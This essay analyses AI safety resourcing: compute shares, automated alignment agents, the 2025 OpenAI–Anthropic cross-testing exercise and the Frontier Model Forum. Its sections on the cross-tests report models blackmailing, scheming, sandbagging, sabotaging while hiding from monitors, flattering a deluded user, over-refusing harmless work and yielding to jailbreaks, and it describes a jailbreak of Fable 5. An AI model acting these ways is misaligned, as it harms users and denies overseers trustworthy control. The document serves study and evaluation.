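Spending a small share of computing power on safety doesn't show that a company neglects it. Anthropic points out that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on machines, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Companies can also make sacrifices for safety that don't appear in a computing budget. When the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's heavy spending of computing power on faster AI research, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this ordinary business and listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, in a reply that thezvi reproduces. One was to withhold its Mythos-class models from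 general release from February until June 2026, while it strengthened safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He believes that this gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

### Auditing the share

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures. According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), auditors checking such figures would have to confirm that the machines they can see are doing the work the company claims, and that the company is not using others they can't see. Otherwise the company could report a large safety share in one data centre while training a new model in another.

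*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an accounting method in which a company logs every job, converts the hours on different processors into a common unit, and separates capability work from everything else. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's 6 percent would probably shrink under this rule, because the company reports moving mixed work out of the safety category when its safety and capability benefits were equal, not whenever it had any capability benefit.

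Companies would have an incentive to relabel capability work as something else. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore prefer a rule that sometimes counts harmless work as capability work to one that misses some capability work. The simplest rule would count everything a company does as capability work, but a limit on capability work would then leave the company no reason to put its remaining machines into safety. All these proposals come from people who want to slow AI development, which is a more ambitious aim than protecting a safety budget. But audited records of this kind would have done much to settle what happened to OpenAI's 20 percent.

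### Automated alignment researchers

OpenAI's 2023 plan to automate alignment research now has some experimental support from a competitor. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that tried to fix ten known failures in small AI models. These included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

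Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and had about half an hour on one H200, a high-end Nvidia processor, to train a model with it. A separate program scored the model on several public safety tests and disqualified methods that significantly damaged its general abilities. The agents could read one another's results before trying again. For all ten failures, the model trained with the leading method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had not seen.

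Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it is likely to be inflated by chance variation in the scores. The human group may not represent the strongest researchers, since those at frontier developers may have more time and better resources. The study is better evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents try many methods and people refine the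 promising ones.

Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. But the $4 does not include the processors used to train the small models, which adds 75 processor-hours for each failure (150 attempts of half an hour each).

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, from April 2026, nine agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers, given a week, closed 23 percent. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour week for both researchers would cost $12,000, so the agents cost more but closed much more of the gap.

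Both experiments used problems on which a computer could measure progress. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research instead involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so agents may produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The developer would then be confident that a misaligned model was aligned.

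### When computing power replaces staff

If such results carry over to the largest models, developers will be able to use computing power for some safety work that staff now do. This will make the work cheaper but also dependent on processors, which product teams want far more than they want safety specialists.

A formula that economists often use for production shows what this does to a safety team:

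safety work done = staff^(1 − k) × computing power^k

Here k is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with how much the work depends on computing power. Suppose the company takes away half of the team's machines to finish a product. The team gets 13 percent less done if k is 0.2 and 43 percent less if k is 0.8. These values of k are invented, but they show why a team that has automated most of its work needs a stronger guarantee of access to machines than one made up mainly of specialists.

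A developer might also do more safety work if it becomes cheaper. But agents speed up capability research too, which makes the computing power used for that research more valuable. Anthropic's figures for July don't show which effect is stronger. Safety's share was twice as high in research done by agents as in research overall, but this may only be because the overall total includes large training runs.

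Computing needs may rise as the failures become harder to find. Chen and colleagues expect some to appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. On one processor, 150 attempts take about three days if each lasts half an hour, but would take 300 days if each lasted two days.

Automation does not remove the need for staff either. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If Bowkis and colleagues are right about hidden errors, alignment research will need even more careful review. A developer could then be short of both processors and people who can judge the results. Staff can also defend a safety budget. Sutskever argued for his team's share of computing power, and Leike made the shortage public when he resigned. If the researchers are automated, a developer may be able to cut their computing power without anyone objecting.

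The results of automated research are easier to share than the computers it runs on. Chen and colleagues published their code and tests, and found that the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Another developer might therefore be able to use a method without paying for the whole search that found it. In 2023, OpenAI promised to share the results of its alignment work broadly and described the safety of other companies' models as an important part of that work.

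### How quickly a reserve can move

A developer can usually redirect its own resources faster than a shared evaluator can, because the evaluator has other clients. OpenAI expanded its testing of Astra within days of changing its view of the model, and Anthropic moved about 150 engineers after the testing incidents of 2026. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

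But the company can take internal resources back just as quickly. OpenAI's flex system was meant to move computing power between quarterly budgets, yet OpenAI still refused the Superalignment team's requests. Anthropic told prospective investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, so some release could nearly always use the safety team's machines. Money that a developer has already paid into a common fund takes longer to redirect, but a product team can't take it back when a release runs late.

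According to thezvi, Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon on cloud computing, regardless of how much it uses. This gives it a strong reason to keep the machines busy, so in practice a safety reserve of computing power would be a right to interrupt other work. The reserve's value would depend on who in the company could use that right.

Companies that move computing power out of capability research may not give it to safety. The think tank IFP proposes that once automated AI research passes a specified risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to move computing power and talent out of that research. Companies could use these resources to make further automation safer, or to serve customers and develop new applications. In a hypothetical example by Larsen and Dean, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing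 power. The share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, while the share for research that does not advance capabilities, including safety research, rises only from 4 to 11 percent.

Customers at least help pay for the machines, and a safety team might not be able to use all of them at short notice. Chen and colleagues note that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no test, so somebody has to build the test before more processors can help.

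## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published the results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) presents Anthropic's findings on OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2025) published its findings on Anthropic's models under almost the same title and called the exercise the first major one of its kind between two labs.

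### How the companies set it up

Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public, and each company ran the same tests on its own models for comparison. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, too late to be included.

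The testers used each company's public API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to a model and receive its answers. ChatGPT and the Claude app can add instructions and filters that the API lacks, so the results apply to the models rather than the products most people use. Both companies also relaxed some safety filters outside the model that would have interfered with the tests, but neither report names those filters.

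Each company chose which tests to run on the other's models, and mostly used its internal tests with few changes. The companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. Neither report mentions a company having the right to remove anything from the other's report.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's main tool was an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 that plays the user and invents a situation for the model under test. It worked from 250 starting instructions. Another copy of Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without information identifying the model under test. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues attach no meaning to the absolute scores because these depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of starting instructions, but they think clear differences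 between models generally reflect real differences in behaviour. A Claude judge might still favour answers written in Claude's style, even without identifying information.

In the misuse tests, the simulated user asked for help with something clearly harmful, such as planning a terrorist attack, making drugs or writing spyware. The auditor could also encourage cooperation by writing the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a business gives a model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more than Anthropic expected, often in detail and usually after a simple request. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

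A cautious model may also refuse harmless requests. o3 did so most often, in about 4 percent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. These refusals were most common when the simulated user asked for ordinary work in fields such as cybersecurity.

Anthropic also used a second auditor, based on Sonnet 4, that chose its own prompts. Anthropic ran it 50 times on each of the six models, for about half an hour each time, and all six produced some harmful output. In these runs o3 did no better than the Claude models, so its good result in the first set of misuse tests may be partly due to how the first auditor prompted it.

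The tests for sycophancy looked for excessive agreement and praise. Every model except o3 struggled with this to some degree. In the worst conversations, a model encouraged a user who seemed to have delusions. It would generally start by questioning the user's beliefs and suggesting help, then become more encouraging after the user ignored this for a few turns. All six models sometimes did this, Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often. A test with only one question and one answer would probably miss this behavior.

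Other tests gave models a chance to act against the people they worked for. In a fictional scenario that makes blackmail possible, o3 chose blackmail in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. Anthropic had altered the scenario for these two models, so their rates are not directly comparable with the others. All the models occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, Opus 4 slightly more often than the rest. In SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model does an ordinary task and tries to hide a harmful one from a monitor, the Claude models succeeded at sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to OpenAI's models having trouble with Anthropic's software.

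They found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but some concerning behaviour in all of them.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI first tested whether models follow the instruction hierarchy, which gives priority in a conflict to the model's developer, then to the business that builds a product on the model, then to the user. In one test, the user tried to get the model to reveal a password in the system prompt. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. In longer conversations where the user pressed the model to break a rule in the system prompt, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than OpenAI's other models.

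The Claude models did less well on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in roughly 20 ways, for about 1,200 prompts. The main score covers only the most harmful tenth of the results, so a model that resists nearly every attempt can still score badly. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. For example, the grader counted it as a failure when Opus 4 answered a prejudiced landlord by listing lawful criteria for choosing tenants. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak, even after allowing for such mistakes.

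In another test, the model had to act as a maths tutor who guides a student without giving the answer, while the user argued for an exception. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning, which surprised OpenAI.

In the hallucination tests, models had to give facts about real people and short answers to factual questions. OpenAI switched off web search because models do very well on these questions when they can look things up. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also made more errors. On the short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed mainly in how often they answered.

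A model that declines many questions can still be unreliable on those it answers, as the results for music and entertainment show. Sonnet 4 declined 81 percent of these questions and got a quarter of the rest right, or about 5 right answers and 14 wrong ones per 100 questions. Opus 4 declined 62 percent and got half of the rest right, or 19 right and 19 wrong. Users would prefer Sonnet 4 if they want as few false statements as possible, or Opus 4 if they want more answers.

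OpenAI's definition of scheming includes lying, deliberately doing badly on a test and pursuing a goal in ways that work against the user. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had designed 13 scenarios in which a model could gain from scheming. In one, the model must promise not to use a restricted tool and then finds that using it would give a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times on each model. Average scheming rates were below 25 percent for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on schemed more. Some models concluded during a scenario that they were in a test, which OpenAI acknowledges may have changed their behaviour.

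### Limits on comparison

Both companies warn against using the results to rank the models precisely. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and in most tests the software passed requests to use tools as plain text rather than through OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 percent of all conversations. Such mistakes can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that cannot operate the tools cannot use them for sabotage. The software could not run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, so Anthropic left it out.

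The two labs also used different settings. In Anthropic's main auditor tests, the Claude models ran without extended reasoning, whereas OpenAI usually switched it on. OpenAI found that Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without, so this difference could affect the results. OpenAI also left out the "developer message", an extra channel for instructions that its models have and Claude does not. This made the comparison fairer but tested OpenAI's models in a weaker form than customers can use. In the maths tutor test, adding the message raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98.

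Where the tests came from may matter more than any of this. OpenAI's testers found many of the conversations about conflicting instructions by attacking OpenAI's own models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. They developed nearly all the scheming scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenario with Claude's known problems in mind. Such tests show whether a rival's model shares a weakness the tester already knows about, but they may miss weaknesses only the rival's model has. A good score on a competitor's tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a bad score is of a problem.

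In 2026, Mint reported that the exercise had shown Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules. OpenAI's scheming tests do not support such a general claim, because they showed almost no difference between the two companies' models.

### What each side gave and kept

The companies mainly gave each other staff time and the use of their tests. Neither seems to have published how many hours or how much computing power this took. Anthropic's report has eight authors and thanks three people at OpenAI and one at Apollo Research for arranging the exercise. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run overall, but thought more standardised software would make them easier to repeat. Bowman and colleagues, however, write that such coordination takes substantial logistical work and often needs expertise in models the testers do not know well, so they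 expect it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They suggest publishing tests as a way to reach more developers with less effort.

Since each company ran its own tests, neither had to hand over secret test questions. Neither shared its unreleased models, even though OpenAI was only weeks from launching GPT-5. Neither report describes any access to the other company's training data or its models' inner workings. The exchange was slightly uneven, because OpenAI could read and quote passages of Opus 4's reasoning, while Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning.

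Most of this access was already available to paying customers. Anthropic had included OpenAI's models in a separate publication on its blackmail scenario, and any customer could have sent similar requests. The agreement added relaxed filters, an early look at the results and the other company's consent. Exposure, as Askell and colleagues use the term, was low, because a company whose partner did not do its part would have lost little more than some staff time. This probably made the agreement easier to reach, but it also limited what the testers could learn.

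### What the companies already knew

OpenAI's report suggests that Anthropic mostly confirmed what OpenAI's staff had seen. OpenAI's staff had already found that reasoning models did well on safety tests, and they were already working to reduce misuse and sycophancy. Anthropic's less familiar tests covered whistleblowing and odd behaviour such as spiritual talk in very long conversations. OpenAI valued these tests because they checked its models in situations it did not prioritise itself.

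Anthropic had reported both behaviours in Claude before the exercise. Bowman and colleagues write that OpenAI's results taught them about limitations in Anthropic's models, but they do not identify a particular flaw that Anthropic had missed. The high rate of refusals on factual questions may be one, since OpenAI recommended that Anthropic pay attention to it. Anthropic does not seem to have said whether it already knew the rate.

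It is therefore hard to show that either company found a serious danger in the other's models that internal testers had missed. A company also has a reason to present a rival's discovery as something it was already working on. Outsiders could judge this better if each company recorded its expectations before seeing the other's results. Confirmation from a competitor still has some value to customers.

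### The access dispute of August 2025

On August 1, after the tests but before publication, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes an Anthropic spokesman who accused OpenAI's technical staff of using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5, in "a direct violation of our terms of service". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product or train competing models.

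According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which cites reporting by Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on programming, creative writing and safety topics such as self-harm. OpenAI's spokeswoman called Anthropic's decision to block access disappointing and defended testing other companies' systems as standard industry practice. She also pointed out that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API.

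Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse understood this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify.

An exception for safety work is hard to enforce because the same request can serve two purposes. If OpenAI asks Claude to fix a piece of software, the answer may show whether Claude follows instructions safely, but it also shows how good GPT-5 must be to win Claude's customers. Anthropic could see the requests, but not necessarily what OpenAI did with the answers. A contract can limit how a tester uses the results, but the provider must then trust the tester or pay someone to check.

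Limited computing power can be another reason to refuse a competitor access. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most access to Claude from Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained that computing power was limited and that it would be odd to be "selling Claude to OpenAI".

The two companies published their reports later that month despite the dispute. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted how close together the two events were. But Anthropic had finished its tests by then and only had to share the results. If it had cut off access in June, OpenAI might have had to abandon its tests halfway through.

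### The draft agreement of 2026

A binding contract could prevent that. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on September 21, 2026 that the two companies and their lawyers had worked on one that year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers, and neither would have kept the other's data. The deal would not have covered unreleased models, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

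News outlets that relied on The Information's story disagree about the state of the talks. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint describe negotiations still under way in September. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, from the Korean broadcaster SBS, places them early in the year and cites a person familiar with the talks who did not know whether the companies had completed the agreement before July, when an unreleased OpenAI model hacked into other companies' systems. Both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) goes further than SBS's source, claiming that the companies dropped the deal at the contract stage.

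SBS's version best matches The Information's headline and introduction, which refer to a deal the companies had recently "neared". A brief search found no report that they had signed it by December 2026. They may have signed without announcing it, but neither has said it is testing the other's models under such a contract.

The ban on keeping data would address part of the problem behind the 2025 dispute, because a company that deletes Claude's answers cannot later train a model on them. Its effect on safety testing would depend on what counts as data. OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes by rereading Claude's answers. If testers had to delete answers as soon as they scored them, nobody could later correct such mistakes or apply a better grader to the old conversations. Allowing a short retention period or letting the model's owner keep the full record would leave time for checks.

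The reported terms do not include a minimum number of staff, a timetable or a right to publish, so if testers are scarce, either company could still keep its own working on its next model. Competition law is another obstacle, and Amodei has worried that this kind of cooperation between leading developers could violate it.

OpenAI has since committed more firmly to outside evaluators. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four, some of which will see unreleased models, according to ITPro. None of the four is a rival developer. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, but such work does not necessarily include testing one another's models.

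### Can tests after release inform a release decision?

Tests of a model already on sale come too late to affect the decision to release it, but they can still lead the company to add filters, retrain the model or withdraw it. If a company sells a model for nine months and receives a rival's findings after three, a fix can protect users only during the last six. That delay may be acceptable for a model that flatters its users too much, but not for one that could help somebody build a biological weapon, since a single misuse in the first month might do most of the harm.

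Tests can also inform the next release. By the time the 2025 reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Opus 4.1. Both companies reported progress on misuse and sycophancy. OpenAI partly credits its own new training method for GPT-5's improvement on misuse. Neither company claims that the other's findings changed a release. They have not said when they exchanged results, so the findings may have come too late to affect GPT-5.

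A test can stay useful after the model it was first used on is retired. OpenAI could build tests similar to Anthropic's whistleblowing tests and run them on every later model before release. This is probably the best argument for testing models already on the market, because the developer learns about a kind of failure it had not thought to look for. The argument is weaker for dangers that appear only in more capable models. A test on GPT-4.1 could not have shown whether Astra would have critical cyber capabilities more than a year later.

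So far, developers have mostly opened unreleased models for testing to organisations that do not compete with them. The US and UK government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and gave the company their findings before the public release, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, proposed in September 2026 that rival labs review one another's models before release, SBS reports. Some of the most experienced testers would then examine a model while its developer could still delay the launch. However, a competitor would learn what the new model can do shortly before it goes on sale, and would have to lend its testers on a date it did not choose.

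## The Frontier Model Forum's common fund and information exchange

Developers can also cooperate through a joint organisation, without having to lend testers to a rival just before a launch. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In October, as McKay reported in *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director*, they appointed its first director, Chris Meserole, and launched a $10 million fund for independent research on AI safety. Amazon and Meta have since joined. xAI, which makes the Grok models, was not among the six members the Forum listed in May 2026.

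The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page describes the Forum as a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, that does no lobbying. For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify without having the best current model. The company must also have a track record of safety and intend to contribute to the Forum's work.

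Members contribute mostly money, staff time and information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025, without breaking it down by company. If the six members had supplied all of the $3 million in equal shares, each would have paid $500,000. Each company has a seat on the board, and members' biosafety experts meet outside specialists in a working group that has helped write guidance on testing. The report does not mention any member contributing computing power or access to an unreleased model.

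### The AI Safety Fund

The fund is separate from the Forum's operating budget. The Forum gives its size as $12 million in the annual report and "$10 million+" elsewhere. The money came from the four founding companies, three foundations (Patrick J. McGovern, David and Lucile Packard, and Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who co-founded Skype. The Forum does not list Amazon or Meta as donors and has not broken down the total by donor.

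The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian an independent administrator when the first round opened in April 2024. That round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests and on methods for finding dangerous capabilities and detecting deception by AI models.

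The fund helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. Safety teams, regulators and academics can now use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. As of December 2025, the prompts were still unpublished, pending a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous.

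The second round took longer. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the call for proposals closed in January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November, ten months after the deadline, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 during that wait.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research is building monitors that try to detect scheming from a model's outward behaviour. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University is comparing people's performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The average grant was about $470,000, up from about $330,000 in the first round.

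The announcement mentions a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers or explain whether member companies influence its decisions. These omissions became more important when Meridian left. The Forum's board consists of executives from the six companies, and several grantees, including SecureBio and Apollo, test those companies' models. A grantee that hopes for another grant may hesitate to embarrass a donor. Meridian's independence would have given some protection against this, though it is hard to know how much.

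By 2026, little of the money was left. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which would leave $2.8 million of the $12 million before running costs. But the executive director wrote in the annual report that more than $10 million had already been allocated, so the remainder may be under $2 million. The Forum doesn't explain the difference. It plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, and its current *AI Safety Fund* page announces neither a third general round nor new donations.

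### How far $12 million goes

If spent on outside testing, the fund's $12 million would pay for 20 to 40 limited audits of a developer, or at most 12 deeper ones, according to a rough estimate by Brundage and colleagues. That might cover the six members for a few years if each had one limited audit a year, but not if each wanted one for every important release.

The $12 million fund is more than twice the Forum's own revenue over two years, which was $5 million, but it is tiny compared with what the companies spend. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every six hours.

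These comparisons show that the donors could afford to give much more. They don't show that the fund achieved little, because an audit covers one company for a limited time, whereas developers can reuse the virology test on many models. Ten times the money might not have produced ten times as many good tests, since few people can write them. The Forum received about 100 proposals, which suggests that there was more work to fund, but it has not published how many of the rejected ones were good.

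### What the fund can't supply

A fund solves part of the public-goods problem. If the four developers in the earlier example split the cost of the test that none would build alone, each gains 0.15 units. The virology test is probably a real example of such a test, because every developer needs to know whether its models could help someone make a virus more dangerous, and none gains much commercially from writing the questions.

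The fund does not stop free riding. Amazon and Meta, which are not listed as donors, can use the virology test, and so can developers outside the Forum. This wide access is good for safety, but it gives the donors less reason to pay again. Philanthropists supplied some of the money, which reduced the companies' share of the cost.

Grants also can't replace the resources that members keep to themselves. Studying how deception develops during training requires versions of a model saved at different stages, and testing safeguards before a launch requires the unreleased model. The December announcement doesn't offer either one or mention free computing power. Grantees can buy processor time and use public models, which is enough for many of the funded projects. Apollo's monitors, for instance, are "black box" by design. But researchers who know they can't get inside access may not propose projects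 that depend on it, so the list of grants doesn't show how much research the lack of access prevents.

The members have therefore shared the resources they least needed to keep in reserve. The fund also could not have supplied extra testers for an urgent release, because ten months passed between its deadline and the award.

### The information-sharing agreement

Information costs even less to share, but it is more sensitive. On March 28, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year settling the scope and legal protections. They had also tried this on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers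 at the other companies.

Suppose one member discovers a jailbreak that might work on other companies' models. It first decides whether to share the discovery, since the agreement is voluntary. The information must also fall into one of three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, such as the identity or methods of people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
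- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously

The information goes only to other members. They may use it for nine listed safety and security purposes, including improving safeguards, designing tests and training a model to fix a known weakness, but not to build a more competitive product. That limit is probably hardest to enforce for the third category of information, since a rival's capabilities also matter to a company's product plans.

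The Forum does not seem to have published the agreement. Its summaries don't mention a deadline for warning other members or a penalty for misusing shared information. They also don't specify whether a member that contributes nothing can keep receiving warnings.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the Forum's information exchange from incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions, and is meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a defined threshold, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

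A developer that notices a few users trying and failing to use a new jailbreak might warn the other members. If someone later used the jailbreak to attack a hospital, the developer might have to report the attack to a regulator. Meanwhile, its staff would have to close the attacker's account, block the jailbreak and find out what else the attacker had done.

The Forum argues that companies would share fewer near misses with other members if doing so automatically created a duty to report them to a regulator. The regulator may also have nobody who can act on the reports.

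Response takes the most staff, and at the worst time. According to the brief, the affected developer would lead, perhaps with help from outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies. The brief does not list other developers, although their engineers may know the most about the problem. The Forum's members have an arrangement for warning one another, but they have announced none for lending staff when a problem they were warned about occurs.

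### The argument over secrecy

The Frontier Model Forum defends confidentiality on the grounds that companies will stop sharing information if they expect to suffer for it. A developer that admits a weakness could be fined, sued or criticized in a competitor's advertising. Publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would also help attackers. In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged such collections, along with information about security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures.

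Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the exchange works. In May the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example, and only the companies that benefit from this claim can check it.

Both concerns are reasonable, and the Forum could help address both by publishing how many warnings members sent each quarter, how many led to a change and how long the changes took, without describing any jailbreaks. With only six members, even totals might reveal something about one company, but an outside auditor could check the records and publish a summary. The Forum has promised more updates on lessons learned, so it may yet do something like this.

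### Evidence that a safeguard changed

A member has publicly confirmed at least one use of the exchange. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorized attempts to train rival models on their own models' answers. OpenAI confirmed taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies have a strong commercial reason to cooperate, because US officials believe such copying costs them billions of dollars a year. Even so, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that uncertainty about competition law limited what the companies shared. The report does not identify any safeguard that changed because of this sharing.

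In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding with the White House and the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On June 12, three days after the launch, the government then imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone.

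Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier, an automated filter for requests, that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also stops more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

So one member's finding led another member to change its safeguard. But neither Anthropic nor Axios mentions the Forum's agreement, and the government had given Anthropic a far stronger reason to act than a confidential warning could. Anthropic considered the finding minor because much weaker models could do the same things. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and fixed the problem or paused access. On either account, the companies had a channel for reporting a jailbreak but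 no agreed way to judge how serious it was.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented a method for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors give each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, for how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the first score matters most and that a jailbreak gets a zero on it if it adds nothing to existing tools. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's discovery would have scored zero or close to it.

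Tom's Hardware also points out that the framework closely resembles one Anthropic proposed in July. Five members, all except Meta, publicly welcomed it. The Forum invited comments until December 21 and still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

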